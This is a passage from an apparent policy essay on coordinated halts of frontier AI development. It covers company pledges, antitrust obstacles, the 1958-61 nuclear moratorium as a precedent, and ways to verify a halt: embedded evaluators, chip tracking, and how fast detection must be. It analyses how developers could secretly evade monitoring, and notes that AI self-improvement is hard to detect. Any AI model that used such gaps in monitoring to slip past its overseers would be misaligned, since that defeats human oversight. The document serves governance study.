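| A competitor has a much better safeguard | "Strong evidence" of this, and that Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost | Make a "significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily delay |

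These commitments depend on how far behind rivals are and how safe they can show themselves to be, not on whether rivals halt. A joint halt could still trigger the commitment for a leader if it gave Anthropic clear evidence that no rival would soon have such a model. But neither commitment to delay would apply if rivals already had such a model and had stopped because they couldn't show it was safe.

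Both commitments to delay also depend on evidence about every competitor. If even one careless company has a comparable model, neither commitment applies. The evidence will often be missing because developers keep their best models private for months. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't know enough to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement.

In Anthropic's older policy, the pledge stood until Anthropic invoked the escape clause. Under Appendix A, Anthropic has a duty to delay only once it finds that a scenario applies, so it can now continue when it is unsure whether one does.

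Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer also decide whether the company has to delay. If a risk report covers a highly capable model and its public version is heavily redacted, outside reviewers must examine the report. They may publish their disagreements, but they cannot require Anthropic to delay.

Anthropic kept the three scenarios and their commitments unchanged in version 3.4, in force since July. But "highly capable" now refers to that version's narrower threshold for automated research, so Appendix A may take effect later than it would have under the February version.

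UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that in early November Anthropic told investors that none of its models had crossed the threshold for automated research, but that one might soon. The company admitted that it might not notice the crossing in time. Two weeks later, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy. If that part was the threshold for automated research, the commitments to delay could already matter.

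On 4 June, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, which is much closer to a real conditional commitment. It also set out what a credible pause would need. Felstead quotes its call for "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" to stop under the same conditions and check on each other. The parties would have to agree what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. But Anthropic didn't say how many rivals would be enough, or who would decide that they had stopped. It published version 3.4 five weeks later without adding a scenario for a joint pause, which would have been an easy way to turn the expectation into a commitment.

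### Stopping everyone when one model fails

A threshold pledge settles who must join a halt but not what sets it off. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed an answer in 2023, while working at GovAI. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside assessors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops building and releasing similar models, restricts access to any already in use, and stops publishing related research.
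3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the failed model, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet set safety thresholds.

This would help Alder in June, because if its failed test also stopped Birch, Alder would have much less to lose by reporting the result honestly. But Birch would have to stop because of Alder's failure, so it would have a strong reason to argue that its model wasn't similar. Alaga and Schuett suggest comparing models by design, size, training data or computing power, but don't settle on a measure. A company that was far behind might welcome a failed test, since it would stop the leaders.

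False alarms would also do more harm, because one could stop every company. Suppose five companies each test one safe model, and the test wrongly fails 5 percent of safe models, as in the earlier example. The chance that at least one model fails and everybody stops is 23 percent. If the others stopped only after the same model failed a second, independent test, the chance would drop to about 1 percent. Alaga and Schuett want a high threshold for the same reason, though they warn that one set too high would let dangerous models through. They also advise developers to plan other uses for idle chips and not to promise release dates, which would make a halt less painful.

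The idea had support among specialists from the start. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But agreeing that companies should pause leaves open how to get five of them to do it together.

### What companies and their staff signed in 2026

The July staff letter, "Pacing the Frontier", said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). It asked the US government to help build those tools but did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorsed the letter and also read it as a call to prepare for future coordination. The signatories made no promise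 about their own work and could not bind their employers. According to Axios, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, but this did not commit the company to anything.

At 10 in the morning on 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) records how the heads of other leading companies responded over the next nine hours. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct".

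None of them endorsed a halt, because Amodei had ruled one out, writing that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In the essay, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. Limits on the speed of progress, which would have burdened the companies most, were part of the coordination that nobody had yet promised. In their posts that day, the other three agreed with the direction but accepted no specific duty. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

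The coordination step could lead to something like a conditional halt. Holland & Knight, a law firm, suggests that companies might agree on capability checkpoints, though they have not done so. For example, if a model could break into computer systems at a certain rate, its development would stop until it passed set safety checks.

The White House accord followed on 29 September. Six executives signed it alongside President Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Hindustan Times, the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the one-page text. Each company promises four things:

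- controls to monitor its models during training and use, and to prevent them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team to check that the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them as well;
- an independent committee of its board to oversee all this and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. A company must fix the problems it finds, but none of the four promises requires it to stop training, even while it does so. OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning was on hold on the day of the signing, after its September security failure, but the promises would not have required that pause.

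The accord isn't conditional on rivals either, since the signatories say they will keep their promises whether or not the law requires it. That makes it firmer than the posts of 12 September, but the promises are easy to keep and hard to enforce. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own.

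### Why a joint halt may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But some kinds are illegal *per se*, meaning that a court will condemn them without considering the justification. These include agreements between competitors to restrict output, because companies that jointly produce less can usually charge more. Felstead points out that a joint halt has exactly this form. Alder and Birch would be agreeing not to develop and release products that their customers want.

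A good motive might not protect the companies. In 1978, an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering was dangerous. The court rejected this defence, holding in effect that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks frontier AI may deserve different treatment, since the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who had bought nothing from the companies. A judge might agree, but a company's lawyers would first have to consider the prospect of years of litigation and, if the judge disagreed, damages of three times the loss.

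According to Holland & Knight, a court would see a promise to slow development together very differently from a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. An existing law on joint research partly protects such research projects, but it probably wouldn't help Alder, whose promise is useful only because it covers the timetable.

The features that make a promise credible also make it easier to prosecute. A vague hope that everyone will slow down is hard for a prosecutor to attack, but it is useless to a rival. A written pledge with a trigger, a duty to notify the others, inspections and a penalty for cheating is much easier to believe, but it would also give a prosecutor proof that an agreement existed and what its terms were. A threshold pledge would be especially exposed, since it is designed to make companies sign because their competitors have signed.

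### The lawsuit of September 2026

On 18 September, within a week of the endorsements, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all such subscribers in the United States. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, the plaintiffs say the companies made an illegal deal, mostly on 12 September, to slow AI development, and that subscribers will get less for their money.

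The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. They object that the companies took a "shortcut" by replacing individual responsibility with collective restraint, as Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reports. They trace the coordination to the July staff letter. They do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer argues that the danger of AI is too great to leave to private deals between profit-making companies.

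The suit was 11 weeks old in early December. Class actions of this size usually take years, and at that age the parties in most are still arguing over whether the complaint describes a breach of the law. The plaintiffs will probably struggle most to show that there was an agreement. Three executives publicly agreed with an essay that proposed no specific limit, and none said what they would do or when. That vagueness made the endorsements nearly useless as commitments, but it is also a good legal defence. A signed pledge to halt would give future plaintiffs a much stronger case.

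### Whether the companies need an exemption

Amodei had anticipated the difficulty. The September essay suggested that the government mediate between the companies, or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin.

Officials were not keen on an antitrust waiver. Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, carried a survey of their views. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that big companies would use it to keep out small ones. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety, and promised a meeting to any developer with a specific concern. The department was reportedly considering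 new guidance.

Two former officials also argued that no exemption was necessary. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said existing laws already dealt with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, said that companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products", and that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reported that almost no one on a panel of antitrust experts wanted Congress to write an exemption, though many thought guidance would help. One recalled a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that kept competitors out.

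This argument is convincing for most safety work, because companies can warn each other about attacks, share test methods and report incidents without agreeing to produce less. The argument is much weaker for a joint halt. Kanter is right that Alder may lawfully stop by itself, but that doesn't help if Alder would keep a long halt only when Birch stops too. Most experts who say existing law can handle genuine safety cooperation have not said whether an agreement to stop training would qualify. One member of the Chamber's panel, citing the engineers' case, doubted that agencies may weigh safety against lost competition at all.

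### An auditor, guidance or a statute

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme, from voluntary to compulsory. The legal risk differs widely between them, on Felstead's assessment.

| Version | What holds developers to it | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because each company decides alone |
| Joint agreement | Their promises to each other | High, because a court may treat it as illegal per se |
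| Shared auditor | An auditor that tests everyone's models and triggers the pauses | Intermediate |
| Legal requirement | The law | Largely disappears |

The shared auditor is the best option companies could set up themselves. Alder and Birch would each sign a separate contract with the same assessor, which would test their models and order the pauses. They would not need to negotiate with each other or see each other's results. This arrangement is easier to defend legally than a direct agreement, but it still carries risk. Alder's failed test would keep Birch's product off the market, so a court could treat the two contracts as one agreement.

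Guidance from the antitrust agencies would reduce that risk. Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, which states whether the department intends to challenge a specific plan. Alder and Birch could submit the exact text of their auditor contracts in January. They would need to start early, and one of the Chamber's experts asked for "prompt (!)" replies. The two agencies set a precedent in 2014 with a statement reassuring companies that they could share technical information about cyberattacks. That statement did not deal with limits on output, so new guidance would have to go much further to cover a halt.

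Guidance also binds only the agencies that issue it. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue, although a judge might find the agencies' view persuasive. A later administration could withdraw the guidance, perhaps in the middle of a halt. An official who can give or refuse assurances to particular companies also has some power over them, which is a reason to publish the terms.

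A statute is the only one of these routes that would make a joint halt clearly lawful. If Congress required developers to stop when a model crossed a set threshold, they would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. A statute would also prevent American companies from free riding by refusing to sign. Felstead thought in June that such a law was the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. The law would not bind Chinese developers, so a long halt would also need an agreement between governments.

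Alder doesn't have to wait for any of this if it makes only part of its promise conditional. It could promise to halt for six weeks after a failed test whatever Birch does, and to continue the halt for up to nine months if the auditor confirms that Birch has stopped. The first six weeks would use up half of Alder's lead. Alder would decide on that initial halt by itself, so it should raise little antitrust concern. Birch would also have time to respond to a halt already under way, which is easier to believe than an announcement that Alder will stop if somebody else does.

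## Proving that work has stopped

Alder's longer halt depends on an auditor who can confirm that Birch has stopped too. Outsiders cannot easily tell, because a company that has halted training still sells its existing models, so its data centres stay busy and its staff keep coming to work. Three governments had a similar problem when they stopped nuclear tests in 1958, and for almost three years they relied on each other's word.

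### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

In August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year if the Soviet Union did not test either. The suspension would start on 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva. Britain joined the offer. The Soviet Union tested twice in early November and then stopped, though nobody had signed a treaty. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower let the American promise lapse, saying that the United States was free to test again but would give notice first. The Soviet government said it would not resume unless the West did.

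Each side could detect large explosions in the atmosphere from far away, by their shock waves and radioactive debris. Small underground explosions were much harder to distinguish from earthquakes. Scientists from both sides had proposed a network of about 170 monitoring posts on land and ten on ships, with inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the governments never built it.

At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. Dozens more followed within about two months, including the largest ever detonated. Soviet leaders blamed international tension and tests by France, which had never joined the moratorium. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962.

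No firm evidence has emerged that anyone secretly tested a weapon during the moratorium, but the West missed the Soviet Union's preparations to resume testing. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that these had gone on in secret for many months, and he vowed "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He added that a free society could not keep its best scientists on standby for tests that might never happen. The Americans had also done secret work during the moratorium. In 1960 and 1961, the Los Alamos laboratory ran dozens of experiments that each released less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT, and the US government decided for itself that these were not tests.

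Birch could likewise keep a promise not to train while it designed its next model, collected data and installed more chips. An inspector would truthfully report that Birch had stopped training, but Birch would restart well ahead of where it left off. The agreement between Alder and Birch should therefore state which preparations are allowed and require notice before either restarts training.

### What a halt has to make visible

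According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the finished model. That difference largely determines how easily an inspector can detect training or running a model.

| Work that a halt might cover | What would reveal it | How hard it is to see |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Electricity use, traffic between chips, records of computing jobs | Easiest |
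| Training moved to another site | Chip sales records, leases, visits to other data centres | Fairly easy if every large site is registered, hard otherwise |
| Research without large runs | Interviews, code, records of small experiments | Hard |
| Existing models helping to build their successors | Logs of what the company's own models are working on | Hardest, because it looks like ordinary use |

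The work in the last row is becoming more important. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If that is right, a halt that covered only large training runs would let much of the work that speeds up progress continue.

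In 1963, the nuclear powers banned the tests they could most easily detect, which were those in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty did not cover underground tests. Alder and Birch could likewise start with a firm rule for large training runs and a more modest one for research. But underground testing continued for decades after the treaty, and research could continue just as easily.

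### Evaluators inside the company

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff, much as banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of such evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and called this the key step for verifying any promise about pacing. The team would check whether Anthropic kept its commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day.

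Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators published, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

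Anthropic gave METR fairly generous terms. Six METR employees have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators get less generous terms, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers investigate narrow questions and need its approval to publish.

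METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, which began before the embedding programme and was separate from it, showed what an outsider can learn from internal data. Over 11 weeks, METR saw internal performance, computing and staffing data and interviewed about 15 employees, but it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It reported that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, which is the kind of information an inspector would need to check a halt.

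METR also disagreed with Anthropic about whether a trigger had been met. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR added that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration in AI development. A developer that lets an outsider publish such a disagreement has given up some of its power to reinterpret its own rules.

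METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, however, that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers could not check METR's reasoning. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but said the redacted details would give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

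OpenAI has given outsiders less access than Altman promised. After the July break-in, METR and Redwood Research planned a two-day visit, which grew to six days over three visits. They pointed out gaps in the records and received a more complete set only on the last visit, though they praised the access OpenAI eventually gave. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

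- Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.
- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. OpenAI acknowledged that this is narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).
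- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves in advance which models, documents and researchers it may consult.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

None of the four can read OpenAI's internal chat, according to a researcher quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved. Staff may be wary of such conversations anyway, after OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute over outside contacts. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI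 chose good partners but did not meet Altman's commitment.

These projects examine how models behave and how well OpenAI's safeguards work, so even if they fully succeeded, they would not show that training had stopped. METR could study the largest run thoroughly and still be unable to establish that it was OpenAI's only one. To certify a halt, an evaluator would need a list of every data centre Alder owns or rents, continuous access to the records of jobs running there, and freedom to question anyone on the staff. It should also be free to announce a restart without Alder's approval. OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That delay is sensible for a security hole, but Birch would need to hear about a restart immediately.

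### Checks on the chips

An evaluator inside Alder sees only what Alder has or admits to having. Checks on hardware could reveal some of what the evaluator misses, because a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips and most of the chips sit in relatively few large data centres. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rated how ready various checks were. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt.

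| Purpose | No technical obstacle in 2025 | Needed significant work | Lacked a working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the chips | Tracking shipments, inspecting data centres | Gathering chips into registered data centres | Location checks built into chips |
| Seeing or limiting their use | Monitoring at the data centre | Deciding which data centres to monitor | Controls built into chips, monitoring by software |
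| Following research | Tracking key researchers, protecting whistleblowers | Auditors inside companies, bans on specific research | AI systems that act as auditors |

To find chips, inspectors would start with manufacturers' sales records, then visit data centres to count them. A chip could also help to show its location by answering a signal from a server at a known place. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. The rating for location checks may be out of date, since the chipmaker Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built software that estimates location from such delays. But customers choose whether to install the software, so it cannot yet be relied on to locate chips whose owners want to hide them.

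Inspectors can often distinguish training from ordinary use without reading the data. In a large training run, thousands of chips work together and constantly exchange results, while answering a customer's question takes only a few chips, so the two produce different patterns of electricity use and network traffic. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which resembles ordinary use. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 were mainly in reinforcement learning, so inspectors might not have been able to confirm them from electricity readings alone.

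Remote enforcement is mostly still a proposal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes chips with a built-in cap on computation, chips that can connect only in fixed groups, and *offline licensing*, in which a chip stops working once it has used up its allowance unless an authority renews the licence. Offline licensing would build expiring approval into the hardware, where Alder's chief executive could not simply order engineers to remove it. According to the paper, some of these mechanisms are not ready to deploy, particularly those that require hardware changes.

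A developer can already use a cruder method, which is to disconnect its chips and let inspectors confirm that they have no power. Barnett treats this as a last resort for governments that don't trust the monitoring, because it also ends the income from existing models. Alder could lose less income by disconnecting only the chips it had reserved for training, if inspectors could monitor the rest.

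### Catching a cheat in time

The earlier penalty calculation included the chance of detecting a breach but not how long detection takes. Suppose Birch is only L months behind Alder when both halt, and then secretly carries on at a fraction v of its normal speed. Inspectors take D months to notice, and Alder takes another R months to get its own training going again. By then Birch's position relative to Alder, in months of normal progress, is

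v(D + R) − L.

If the result is positive, Birch has overtaken Alder by the time Alder restarts. For example, suppose Alder has a two-month lead, detection takes four months and restarting takes half a month. Birch draws level after two months, is two months ahead when inspectors catch it, and is two and a half months ahead when Alder restarts.

| Alder's lead | Time to detect | Birch's speed while cheating | Birch's position when Alder restarts |
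|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 months | Full | 2.5 months ahead |
| 2 months | 1 month | Full | 0.5 months behind |
| 7 months | 4 months | Full | 2.5 months behind |
| 2 months | 4 months | One quarter | About 0.9 months behind |

Cutting detection time to one month is enough to protect Alder, and so is a seven-month lead. The last row shows that even slow inspections can help. If they make large runs too risky, a cheater has to work on a smaller scale and makes less progress before anyone notices.

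A longer lead protects only the leader against a rival's cheating. If Alder cheated for the same four and a half months, its lead over Birch would grow from two months to six and a half. Birch should therefore insist on fast detection no matter how far behind it is.

Detection time also varies, so an average can mislead. If the lead is two months and a restart takes half a month, inspectors have a month and a half to catch Birch. Monthly inspections with a 50 percent chance of success each would give them one attempt in that time. Weekly checks with a 20 percent chance each would give them six attempts and, if the results were independent, a 74 percent chance of catching Birch in time.

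Most outside scrutiny of AI developers has been much slower than this. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, longer than the two-month lead in the example, and Illinois will require annual audits. Neither is meant to verify a halt, but an inspector who arrived only after a rumour of cheating would probably be too late. An inspector who already worked in the building and saw the job records every day might notice a large new run within days.

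### Showing restraint between governments

Governments would need similar assurance from each other before a long halt. Patell and Guest studied a narrower kind of restraint, in which the United States would build powerful AI but show its rivals that it would not use the technology to threaten another country's survival.

A government can make its promise more credible by convincing others of its intentions, or by changing its own options so that its intentions matter less. The strongest version of the second approach is a *foreclosure guarantee*, a step that makes breaking the promise very difficult or impossible. For a leading state that wanted to show it had stopped training, the nearest equivalent would be to disconnect its training chips while a rival's inspectors watched. It could reconnect them later, but the inspectors would either see it happen or report that they had been shut out.

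Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is uncertain about what AI can do and what America intends, as real governments are. The United States might then need to raise its rival's confidence only somewhat, and only until the strategic situation changed. Similarly, a halt would not require China to believe that America had stopped for good, as long as China expected to learn of a restart before losing too much ground.

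A halt by companies alone might not reassure China. Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. The Chinese and American governments would each want to know what the other was doing in its own laboratories. Barnett expects military data centres and classified research to be among the hardest things to check, because even a government that is complying with the halt may refuse to let inspectors in.

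### Why delay makes checking harder

Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. One reason is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Estimates of the saving range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations. If the saving is threefold a year, then after two years a run just under the limit could produce a model that would have needed nine times as much computation when the agreement began. If it is sixtyfold, the factor would be 3,600. The limit would have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips.

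Chips also become harder to trace as they spread. Barnett thinks tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding those already sold, so every year without a register adds to the number that will be hard to find.

Verification would change most once somebody had trained a dangerous model. Anyone who has the model can copy it, and no developer can prove that every copy has been deleted. Inspectors would then have to monitor the use of models as well as their training, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. If the model could do AI research, tracking human researchers would achieve much less.

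These arguments don't establish a deadline, because estimates of efficiency vary enormously and Barnett admits that nobody may recognise the point of no return. But a register of chips and a right to inspect large data centres would be useful even if governments never ordered a halt, and verification gets harder the longer they wait.

### Secrecy, spying, power and cost

Developers object that inspectors could leak their methods. According to Reuters, the safeguards under discussion include having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another simultaneously. Under the second rule, an auditor shared by Alder and Birch would need a separate team for each company. But a halt inspector has less to reveal than METR did, because METR had to explain why research was speeding up. A report that "Birch ran no training job above the limit this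 week" is useful to Alder and discloses almost nothing about Birch's methods.

Spying is harder to dismiss as a risk when the inspectors come from a rival country. Instruments that record only electricity use and network traffic would reveal less than a person walking around the building. An AI auditor that reported only whether a rule had been broken might reveal less still, but no working prototype existed in 2025. Until one exists, governments will probably have to exempt some military sites and accept less certainty that work has stopped.

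A system that can stop AI training everywhere would also give enormous power to whoever controls it. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand government authority, but argue that controlling dangerous AI after developers have built it would require even more intrusive measures. That is a fair reason to act early, but officials could still abuse the system. Dividing the power to renew chip licences among several countries, and limiting that power to large training runs, would help prevent this.

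Disconnecting chips to prove that work has stopped could cost hundreds of millions of dollars within weeks. Embedded evaluators are cheap by comparison. METR, which evaluates AI models, raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, roughly what Alder spends on its training chips in 15 days.

Evaluators' independence is a bigger problem than their cost. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR takes no payment from developers but depends on them for access. METR and Redwood admitted that when they drafted and redacted their report on the July break-in, they were influenced by the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Alder could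 reduce that pressure by signing a contract in January that guarantees the evaluator access until several months after any halt ends, and lets it announce immediately if Alder withdraws that access.
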